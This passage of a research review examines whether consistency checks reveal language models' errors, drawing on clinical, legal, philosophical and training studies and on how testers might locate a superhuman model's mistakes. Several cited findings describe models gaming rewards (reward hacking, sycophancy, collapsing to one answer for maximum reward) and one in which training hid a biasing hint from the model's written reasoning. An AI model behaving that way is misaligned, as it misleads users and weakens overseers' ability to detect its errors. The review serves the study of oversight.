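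A model may also approve its own answer but fail to reject a conflicting one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught open models invented facts and later trained them on changed versions. The models then gave the new answer to open-ended questions, but could accept both the old and new answers when asked to verify each separately. A generator–evaluator test would count such a model as consistent, because the test covers only the answer the model produced.

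The test on incomplete reasoning accounts for much of the association. Without it, β₂ falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Leaving out any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above 0.05, but only to between 0.056 and 0.081.

Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that incomplete reasoning resembles a common clinical failure, in which a model gives sensible advice but omits an urgent warning. This explanation does not fit the result well. A model passes the test by recognising that its reasoning is incomplete, so the models that repeated more mistakes seem to have been better at noticing what was missing. A tendency to answer yes would explain the result more simply, but the study cannot confirm it.

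The association also has exceptions. GPT-5.2 averaged higher than Mistral Large on the six tests about examples and properties in the general results (0.78 versus 0.51), but it repeated a smaller share of the clinical mistakes (47% versus 87%).

Proniakin and colleagues selected scenarios that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed, which further limits the conclusions and may make Gemini 2.5 Pro look worse than it is. They also relied on a language model to judge whether each answer repeated the mistake. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more clinical mistakes. When Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained an older open model to agree with itself, its answers became more accurate.

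### Why probability judgements gave a different result

Potash did find that, within every model, larger gaps between probability estimates went with larger errors. The most important difference in design is probably that Potash measured consistency and error on the same question, while Mancoridis and Hitzig measured consistency on one set of tasks and mistakes on another. When two estimates answer the same question, a gap between them guarantees some error. But a model that misjudges its own example of a seizure has not necessarily given bad advice to a patient with epilepsy.

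Results from Ding support this explanation. Agreement between repeated answers correlated positively with correctness on the same questions in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The correlations were weak, with none above 0.6 and only 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on the GPQA science questions. Unlike the link in Potash, this one is not mathematically guaranteed.

The two studies' measurements also differ in precision. Potash compared numerical estimates with exactly calculated probabilities, while each clinical score combines a few pass-or-fail results. Potash's questions ranged from plain calculations to vague descriptions, and differences in difficulty can make inconsistency and error rise together. The clinical scenarios vary less in difficulty because Proniakin and colleagues removed those that both of their test models handled correctly.

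The kind of error may matter too. A wrong probability can conflict with another probability, but many of the clinical mistakes are omissions, such as failing to warn a patient with seizures not to drive. A model could apply the concept of a seizure consistently and still leave out the warning.

Consistency is not always a good sign, even when everything is measured on the same question. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions and scored how faithfully their explanations reflected what determined their answers. Within every model, more consistent answers had less faithful explanations, with correlations between −0.32 and −0.65. This does not contradict Ding's result, because it concerns the reasons for answers rather than their correctness. Some of the correlation could be mechanical, since it is hard to show that a stated reason affected an answer that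 never changes.

A more direct test would apply the generator–evaluator method to the clinical answers. Researchers could ask each model whether its own advice left out an urgent warning, then compare how often it reported an omission in answers that repeated a confirmed mistake and in the other answers.

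## Legal and philosophical questions without agreed answers

Experts could confirm the clinical mistakes because medicine has accepted standards for questions such as how urgently a patient needs care, but many legal, moral and philosophical questions have no accepted answer. If contradictions cluster where answers are hard to verify, they should be most common on these questions.

### Training with and without an answer key

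This prediction is based on how developers train models. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check a model's answers and reward only the correct ones. If a model tends to accept both a mathematical claim and its negation, the checker rejects one of the two answers, and training makes that answer less likely. No program can check whether a punishment was fair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that developers still need human feedback for such subjective tasks, but a person who rates one answer at a time may approve two answers that contradict each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, argue that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can verify the result.

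Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested how well models from 2025 judged philosophical arguments with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the differences were small. Their best guess is that developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophical arguments. It may carry over better in newer models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.8 on this task from 0.065 to 0.050.

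Training can also improve a model well outside the subject of the training questions. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on mathematics with checked answers gained 24 percentage points on a coding test, although its training included almost no programming. Training on chat questions with rewards that never used a correct answer raised its score on the MATH-500 problems from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% after training on checked mathematics. The boundary between subjects with and without answer keys may therefore be less sharp than the argument implies.

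A more basic objection is that a lack of feedback is a reason to expect a high error rate p, but is not evidence about the error correlation ρ. For example, a model that refuses bail to everyone arrested for a felony may be wrong about many of them, but it treats like cases alike.

### Two legal tests from 2023

Fluri and colleagues' bail test shows how a model can be fairly consistent without necessarily being right. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the demographic details, arrest charge and criminal record of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to grant bail. For each suspect, they also wrote ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, for example by changing a misdemeanour to a felony. A worse record should never turn a refusal into an approval, but it did in 78 cases (5%).

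The same model had strong violations on at least 31% of questions in every forecasting check. Fluri and colleagues think the bail decisions were more consistent because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. They add that the decisions were not necessarily legally correct. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a forecast can shift by any amount, while a bail decision changes only if the new record crosses the model's cut-off.

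The second test used a much smaller language model, trained to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each of the 500 test cases was a list of facts. When the researchers reworded one randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only if the model had originally put the probability of a violation near 50%. This matches the difficulty baseline, since a small change is enough to flip a close prediction.

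They then reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily. This flipped half of the "no violation" predictions but only 7% of the "violation" predictions. If rewording only added noise, we would expect the two rates to be closer, unless the model was already much less confident in its "no violation" predictions. Fluri and colleagues interpret the difference as a strong bias towards finding violations. Most of this fragility had not appeared under random rewording.

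### Legal rules and legal interpretation

More recent models can apply legal rules very consistently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. Sympathy marginally influenced the human judges but not the model, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In another experiment, about deciding which jurisdiction's law applied, AI models followed the rules without inconsistency or mistakes, while human judges made some errors.

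Posner suggests that this strength may also be a weakness. If justice sometimes requires a judge to depart from a rule, a model that never does so will be consistently wrong in those cases, and no consistency check based on the rule will detect the error.

Models are less stable when the law does not clearly favour one side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each with the facts and both parties' arguments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again, even with randomness set as low as possible. But the researchers chose hard questions, so the instability may come from their difficulty rather than the lack of an agreed answer.

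In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. They agreed easily on the mechanical parts of the marking scheme and disagreed on the parts that required interpretation. This fits the clustering prediction, although disagreement between models is not the same as one model contradicting itself.

### Rating critiques of philosophical arguments

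Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection to an argument is good. Cooper and colleagues used this to build a dataset in which experts rated critiques of short texts from 0 to 1. It now contains 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated this critique 0.9, while three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05 because a report of someone's moral belief is not a moral claim.

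The researchers score a model by its judging loss. If the model ranks two critiques of the same text in the experts' order, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the experts' ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.7. On an earlier version of the dataset, Cooper and colleagues found average losses of 0.080 for GPT-5 and 0.173 for random ratings.

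Caspar Oesterheld, one of the dataset's creators, ran a preliminary experiment on whether better judges are also more consistent. Oesterheld used 398 critiques with slightly changed wording and collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version from every model. If x is a model's true average rating of a critique and y its true average rating of the rewrite, the measure is

inconsistency = average of (x − y)² / variance of the model's ratings across the dataset

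Like Potash, Oesterheld subtracted the part of the squared difference that chance alone would produce.

Without dividing by the variance, a model could look consistent by rating everything about the same. Suppose rewording shifts two models' ratings by 0.05, and the standard deviation of ratings across the dataset is 0.30 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. The first model's inconsistency is 0.0025/0.09 ≈ 0.03, and the second's is 0.0025/0.0025 = 1. For the second model, a change of wording matters as much as the typical difference between critiques. The correction is imperfect, because a model can increase its variance by giving many ratings of exactly 0 or 1, which may make it easier to be consistent.

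Across 32 models, judging loss and inconsistency correlated at 0.38 (p = 0.03). Better judges tended to be more consistent, but loss accounts for only about 14% of the variation in inconsistency. The result excludes one Qwen3 model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be due to chance, although the rank correlation barely changes (0.35 instead of 0.36).

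GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent, yet its judging loss of 0.173 was the same as for random ratings. The inconsistency measure corrects for giving every critique a similar rating, so that doesn't fully explain the model's low inconsistency. The model seems to respond to features that stay the same when a critique is reworded but have little to do with its quality.

Oesterheld also varied the instructions and randomness for single models. GPT-5 Nano tended to be a better judge in set-ups where it was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.24 across 116 set-ups. For the older Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03 across 105 set-ups.

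*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides a clearer case of repetition. Qwen 3.6-27B gave nearly the same rating to a critique and its rewrite. But it gave an average rating of 0.72 to 58 model-written critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or below, and it rated 29% of them 0.9 or above. These figures may overstate how often the model overrates poor critiques, because the dataset's creators deliberately included some that other models had overrated.

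After training on expert ratings, the model no longer rated any of these critiques 0.9 or higher. In one split of the data, longer training cut its judging loss on new critiques from 0.111 to 0.053. Its ratings were stable under rewording both before and after training, so a paraphrase check would have shown almost none of this improvement. The result also qualifies the argument about feedback, because a few hundred expert ratings provided much of the feedback that an answer key would.

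### Contested and factual questions in the same models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics with a subjective task, choosing an emoji for a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times with little randomness. Their inconsistency was concentrated in the emoji task, where answers varied on more than half of the questions, while both models were highly consistent in mathematics. Even in the emoji task, the models often repeated a wrong answer. The average share of attempts that gave a model's most common answer exceeded its accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of these "wrong" answers may be reasonable, though, since several emojis can suit the same tweet.

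Political controversy has a smaller effect. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to users from different demographic groups. The models' answers were less consistent on contested topics, such as immigration and crime, and on unsettled ones, such as AI's effect on employment. But the average scores for the most and least consistent topics were only 0.10 apart, and scores varied more between models than between topics. Housing costs, which people can look up, also scored low, perhaps because they change quickly and sources differ.

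*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) had six models rate their agreement with a statement and its opposite on a scale from −2 to 2. Consistent ratings should sum to zero. The table shows how far the sums of the published ratings are from zero.

| Statement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dolphin Mixtral | Mixtral | GPT-4o mini | Grok 4.1 Fast |
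|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is an important problem | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Bach is greater than an alternative | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| Pizza is better than an alternative | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| Modern art is more meaningful than an alternative | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

Grok and GPT-4o mini, probably the most capable of the six models, were almost perfectly consistent about climate change. But Grok's ratings conflicted on all three matters of taste, and GPT-4o mini's conflicted on one. For example, Grok disagreed both with the statement that modern art was more meaningful and with its negation. Llama looks consistent on taste because it gave nearly neutral ratings to both versions of each statement, which passes the check without expressing a view. Four statements are too few to establish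 a general pattern.

The best evidence from newer models comes from the benchmarks behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index. One, DTBench, tests decision theory, the study of rational choice, with 407 questions that have correct answers. Another, ACCoRD, uses 567 expert-approved constraints to check whether a model's probabilities and preferences on philosophical and similar questions are logically consistent. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, but that even the best models were far from perfectly consistent on ACCoRD.

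A model that is wrong on 2% of questions can contradict itself on at most 4% of pairs, if its error rate is the same on both versions. Contradictions therefore seem to be more common on the contested questions. But DTBench's answers are multiple choice, while ACCoRD's are probabilities and rankings, which can conflict by much smaller amounts. Part of the difference may come from the form of the answers rather than the lack of agreed answers.

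### Separating difficulty from missing answers

Questions without agreed answers tend to be harder and vaguer than checkable ones, and to require more steps of reasoning. Each of these differences can cause contradictions by itself. All seven models were least consistent on Potash's linked claims in words, even though those questions had exact correct answers.

Some contradictions on moral questions also have little to do with moral uncertainty. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements such as "They should not rob the store". Open-source models disagreed with these "should not" statements 80% of the time, but endorsed the corresponding "should" statements only 29% of the time. Few people consider robbery a contested question, so the models more likely overlooked the word "not", as GPT-3.5-turbo often did in forecasting.

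A conflict between moral answers is not always an error. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that agreeing that someone should do something commits a model to rejecting "should not", but a model can reject both statements if it considers the action optional. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that moral inconsistency can be justified by recognisable moral or contextual reasons. People may therefore disagree even about which rules correct moral answers have to satisfy.

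Researchers could avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they know but withhold from training. For example, they could write tax codes for invented countries, so that a program can calculate every answer and no model has seen the rules before. They would divide the codes into two groups, matched for the number of reasoning steps, the vagueness of the wording and how often the model answers correctly before training. They would train the model with checked answers on one group and reward unchecked answers that raters find convincing on the other. They would then swap the groups for a second copy of the model, to cancel out any difference the matching had missed.

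The researchers would then ask new questions from both groups, each in two versions that should receive opposite answers. The table gives invented results for three possible outcomes, calculated with the violation formula.

| Group and outcome | Error rate | Error correlation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers, in all three outcomes | 5% | 0 | 9.5% |
| Unchecked answers, if only difficulty matters | 5% | 0 | 9.5% |
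| Unchecked answers, if missing feedback causes clustering | 20% | 0 | 32% |
| Unchecked answers, if missing feedback causes repetition | 20% | 0.8 | 6.4% |

In the last row, the model is wrong four times as often as it is on the checked group, but it contradicts itself less often. Judging by violation rates alone, checking answers would seem to have made the model worse.

If the two groups had the same results, the benefits of checked answers might have spread from one group to the other, as they did between mathematics and code. A third copy, trained without any checked answers, would help to rule this out. If it made more errors than the other two, that would mean feedback had mattered.

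Starting with DTBench would take less work. According to the research group Epoch AI, it includes another 130 questions about models' attitudes to decision theory, such as which choice they recommend in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Researchers could run the same consistency checks on these and on the 407 questions with correct answers, keeping the subject and answer format the same. The attitude questions have no answer key, so researchers would have to match the two sets by something other than accuracy, such as the number of reasoning steps. They would also need harder questions with known answers, since the best models now make too few errors on the existing ones for a useful comparison.

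## What each pattern means for finding a superhuman model's errors

The best way to search for a model's errors depends on how its contradictions are distributed, which a tester rarely knows in advance. Suppose a superhuman model answers questions in 100 domains, such as tax law and protein chemistry. Each domain has 1,000 pairs of a yes/no question and its negation, so the model gives 200,000 answers in total. Suppose also that 200 of these answers are wrong under each of the three patterns.

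### The same 200 errors in three patterns

Under thinning and clustering, each wrong answer is paired with a right one, which produces a violation. Under thinning, domains average 2 violations each, a rate of 0.2%. Under clustering, all 200 violations are in one domain, where the rate is 20%. Under repetition, the model gets both questions wrong in 100 pairs, so there are no violations.

The tester can check 10 pairs per domain (1,000 in total), and then 50 more in any domain where they find a violation.

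| Pattern | Wrong answers | Violations | Expected in the first 1,000 checks | Expected in 50 more checks of a flagged domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | 200 | 200 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Clustering | 200 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Repetition | 200 | 0 | 0 | No domain is flagged |

The number of violations in the first round does not distinguish thinning from clustering. For example, the chance of finding exactly one is about 27% under both. If two turn up, their location helps tell the patterns apart, because clustering always puts them in the same domain and thinning does so only about 1% of the time. The 50 extra checks then show which pattern the model has.

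A clean first round is harder to interpret. It happens about 14% of the time under thinning, 11% under clustering, and always under repetition or when the model has no errors. If the tester initially considers these four possibilities equally likely, 1,000 clean checks raise the probabilities of repetition and of no errors to about 45% each. Further clean checks bring both closer to 50% but can't distinguish between them. The results would also be the same whether the model had 200 repeated errors or 20,000.

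### Estimating errors and locating them

Under thinning, consistency checks are useful for estimating how often a model contradicts itself. Checking 100 pairs per domain would find about 20 violations, which puts the violation rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.3% and so sets a minimum for the error rate. But finding some violations doesn't help locate the others. Each one takes about 500 checks to find, and finding half of them requires checking half of all the pairs.

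When violations are clustered, finding some of them shows the tester where to look for the rest. Once the tester has identified the bad domain, checking the rest of it finds all 200 violations after about 2,000 checks in total. Experts can then work out which answer in each pair is wrong, or people can stop relying on the model in that domain. Adversarial search, which found the ring weakness in Go, also works best when failures are close together.

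The map depends on covering every domain. If the tester ran all 1,000 checks in only 20 domains, they would have an 80% chance of missing the cluster. In the other 20% of cases, they would find about 10 violations and overestimate the overall rate by a factor of five.

It also depends on dividing the questions in the right way. Suppose all 200 violations involve double negatives, which occur equally often in every domain. If we sorted the violations by domain, this cluster would look exactly like thinning. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real example. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, was consistent on 86.6% of groups of reformulated questions. Without the category that tests quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), the figure was 97.7%, so more than four fifths of the inconsistent groups were in that category.

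Even knowing exactly where a model contradicts itself may be a poor guide to where it is wrong. Within single models, gaps between probability estimates were associated with larger errors, but generator–evaluator scores did not help locate clinical mistakes. The share of errors that produce contradictions also varies by subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* found that most errors on TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions, persist however the prompt is phrased. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, are much more random, so contradictions would reveal a larger share of them.

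### Questions about neighbouring facts

A check can expose a repeated error only if it includes a related question on which the model does not make the same mistake. That question might be about a neighbouring fact. For instance, a model that has memorised the wrong date for a treaty may still correctly name who was in power when it was signed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, built a test around this idea, with 2,000 factual questions and an average of about eight neighbouring questions for each. If p₀ is the share of attempts on which a model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

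neighbour consistency = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always gets the main question right, but gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 80% and 20% of the time, scores 0.63.

On 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, its accuracy fell to 33.8% after it was shown a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Perfect agreement between attempts was therefore a poor indicator of how firmly the model would hold to an answer.

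Neighbour consistency was more informative. The table shows how far accuracy fell under a weaker form of this pressure, on questions each model originally answered correctly every time.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, top 35% by neighbour consistency | Fall in accuracy, bottom 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
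| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Answers with low scores tended to concern harder and more obscure facts, so fragile knowledge seems to cluster there.

In these stress tests, neighbouring questions detected right answers that a model would easily give up. The tests included only questions the models had answered correctly, and the researchers wrote the neighbours from the known right answer. The results therefore do not show that neighbouring questions catch self-consistent errors.

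A tester without an answer key would have to choose neighbouring questions based on the model's own answer. Suppose a model says that Leibniz, not Newton, wrote the *Principia*. It will probably answer questions about Leibniz's birthplace and profession correctly, so those questions won't reveal the error. Xu and colleagues used such sets of true facts about the wrong person to mislead models with context that was coherent but irrelevant. A useful neighbouring question has to lead back to the disputed fact, as "What did Newton publish in 1687?" does.

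Even a good neighbouring question may be an inefficient way to search. If it exposed a tenth of the repeated errors in the invented example, 10 of the 100,000 pairs would fail, and 1,000 checks would find 0.1 failures on average.

### Changed contexts

Another approach keeps the question and changes what comes before it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added a sentence on the same topic that had no bearing on the answer. Before asking which record a singer released in 2019, for example, they noted that artists can release records at any point in their careers. They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, then calculated

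C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. C3 stands for "cross-contextual consistency", and a high score means that the additions made little difference. The table compares it with ordinary agreement between repeated answers as a way of separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models.

| Questions | AUROC, repeated answers | AUROC, C3 |
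|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.79 | 0.82 |

C3 did better on all six sets, though mostly by small amounts. Wu and colleagues think the added sentences sometimes stop a model from repeating a wrong answer. They do not report results for self-consistent errors separately, so it is unclear how many of them the method catches.

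Consistency checks miss some errors. The researchers found a group of questions, which they call "biased", that models answered badly but consistently in every context. The statistics questions included a significant cluster of these, and C3 was least useful there. The researchers suggest that such questions trigger misconceptions that many models share. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes detecting such "stubborn" errors through a signal inside the model instead.

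### Checks against something outside the model

The most reliable way to expose a repeated error is to check the answer against something that does not depend on the model's beliefs. A second model helps only if it does not share the mistake. Computer programs and physical measurements are more independent.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many answers are hard to find but easy to check. Running a program tests whether it works, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that took mathematicians weeks to find. Suppose a model always gives x sin x − cos x as the integral of x cos x. Differentiating a correct answer should return x cos x, which is about 0.54 at x = 1. Differentiating the model's answer gives x cos x + 2 sin x, which is about 2.22 at the same point. This check exposes the error even though the model gives the same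 answer every time.

A checker that is always right finds every wrong answer, whatever the value of ρ. If every question in the invented example had such a checker, the first 1,000 pairs would reveal an average of two wrong answers under each of the three patterns. He and colleagues add that such checks do not become less reliable as models improve. A compiler, for example, works the same way on a stronger model's code.

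But many questions, including most legal and philosophical ones, have no such connection, and others have only a partial one. For example, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question.

### How training can remove contradictions but leave errors

Developers can also train a model to pass consistency checks. Under thinning or clustering, changing either answer in one of the 200 violating pairs removes the violation. If the model settles on the right view in a share s of these pairs, the number of wrong answers afterwards is

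2 × 200 × (1 − s)

since every pair settled the wrong way now contains two. With s = 0.9, 40 wrong answers remain. With s = 0.5, there are still 200, in 100 matching pairs, which is exactly the repetition pattern. There are no violations in either case, so the checks can no longer show whether training corrected the errors or hid them.

Consistency alone does not lead a model to the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for extracting accurate answers from a model without labels. One method searches the model's internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values when the same claim is marked true and when it is marked false. Truth fits this pattern, but other properties can too. On a set of political claims, most of the methods detected a claim's political leaning rather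 than its accuracy. None of the methods worked reliably across the paper's tests.

The most direct evidence on training comes from majority-vote training, in which a model answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This rewards agreement between attempts at the same question rather than between answers to related questions, but the incentive is similar. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that majority-vote training worked about as well as training with correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems. On a third set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward.

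*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes one such case, in which a small model had to work out how much sugar a solution needed. Its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and received full reward for both answers.

A model can settle on wrong answers long before such a collapse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through majority-vote training of three small models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, while the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Most of the losses were in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On problems where it went wrong, the correct answer made up 41.1% of its attempts while the majority answer was still changing, but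 only 3.3% once the majority had settled. Disagreement among attempts would therefore have warned a tester about these problems early on, but it had almost disappeared by the time the majority settled, while the errors remained. The overall score would not have revealed these losses either, because Llama's average accuracy on the same set of problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start out almost equally likely, random variation in the first few rounds of voting largely decides which one wins. In one simulation, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In the real training runs that the researchers continued for 300 steps, the models settled on an answer to each of 1,792 questions and never changed any of them.

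### When consistency training corrects errors

Majority-vote training often makes models more accurate, though it would be useless if they settled on right and wrong answers equally often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines updates from many problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong votes on different problems have nothing in common, their effects mostly cancel out. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

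Errors do not cancel out when they share a cause. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same share according to a common rule did. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions and on problems that a model revisits many times. The effect of revisiting problems may explain why their results are more favourable than those of Lin and colleagues, who trained models repeatedly on small sets of problems. Because shared errors do not cancel out, consistency training is most likely to correct isolated slips and least likely to correct the shared misconceptions that checks already miss.

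Results on behaviour fit this account. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training for consistency reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored) but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It attributes the difference to how stable each behaviour was before training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested four training methods on two small models. All four made the models follow hints in the prompt less, whether the hints were right or wrong, so the models had learned to discount hints rather than judge them.

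Training can remove other warning signs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) examined questions on which a biasing hint still changed a model's answer after training. With one common method, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning far less often than before, so someone reading the reasoning would have lost the clue that the hint had affected the answer.

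Checks that change the context have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer in many contexts. Its average accuracy under pressure on newly taught facts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative. They warn that the same training could make false beliefs resistant to correction. If it did, the model would repeat its mistakes when the context changed, and the check would miss them.

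### Preserving the signal

Developers can keep some kinds of consistency check out of training. When ArbitrageForecaster repaired some kinds of contradiction, it often left others in place, which suggests that a check can stay informative if nobody trains on it or on anything close to it.

They can also record contradictions before training removes them. In the invented example with s = 0.9, training leaves 20 pairs with two wrong answers, and all 20 are among the 200 pairs that used to fail. Experts who checked pairs from the old list would find an error in one pair out of ten, compared with one in 5,000 if they chose pairs at random. Lin and colleagues used a similar record during training. Their program tracks how often the majority answer to each problem changes and limits further training on problems where the model seems to be settling on a wrong answer. For Llama, this cut the share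 of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, without using any correct answers.
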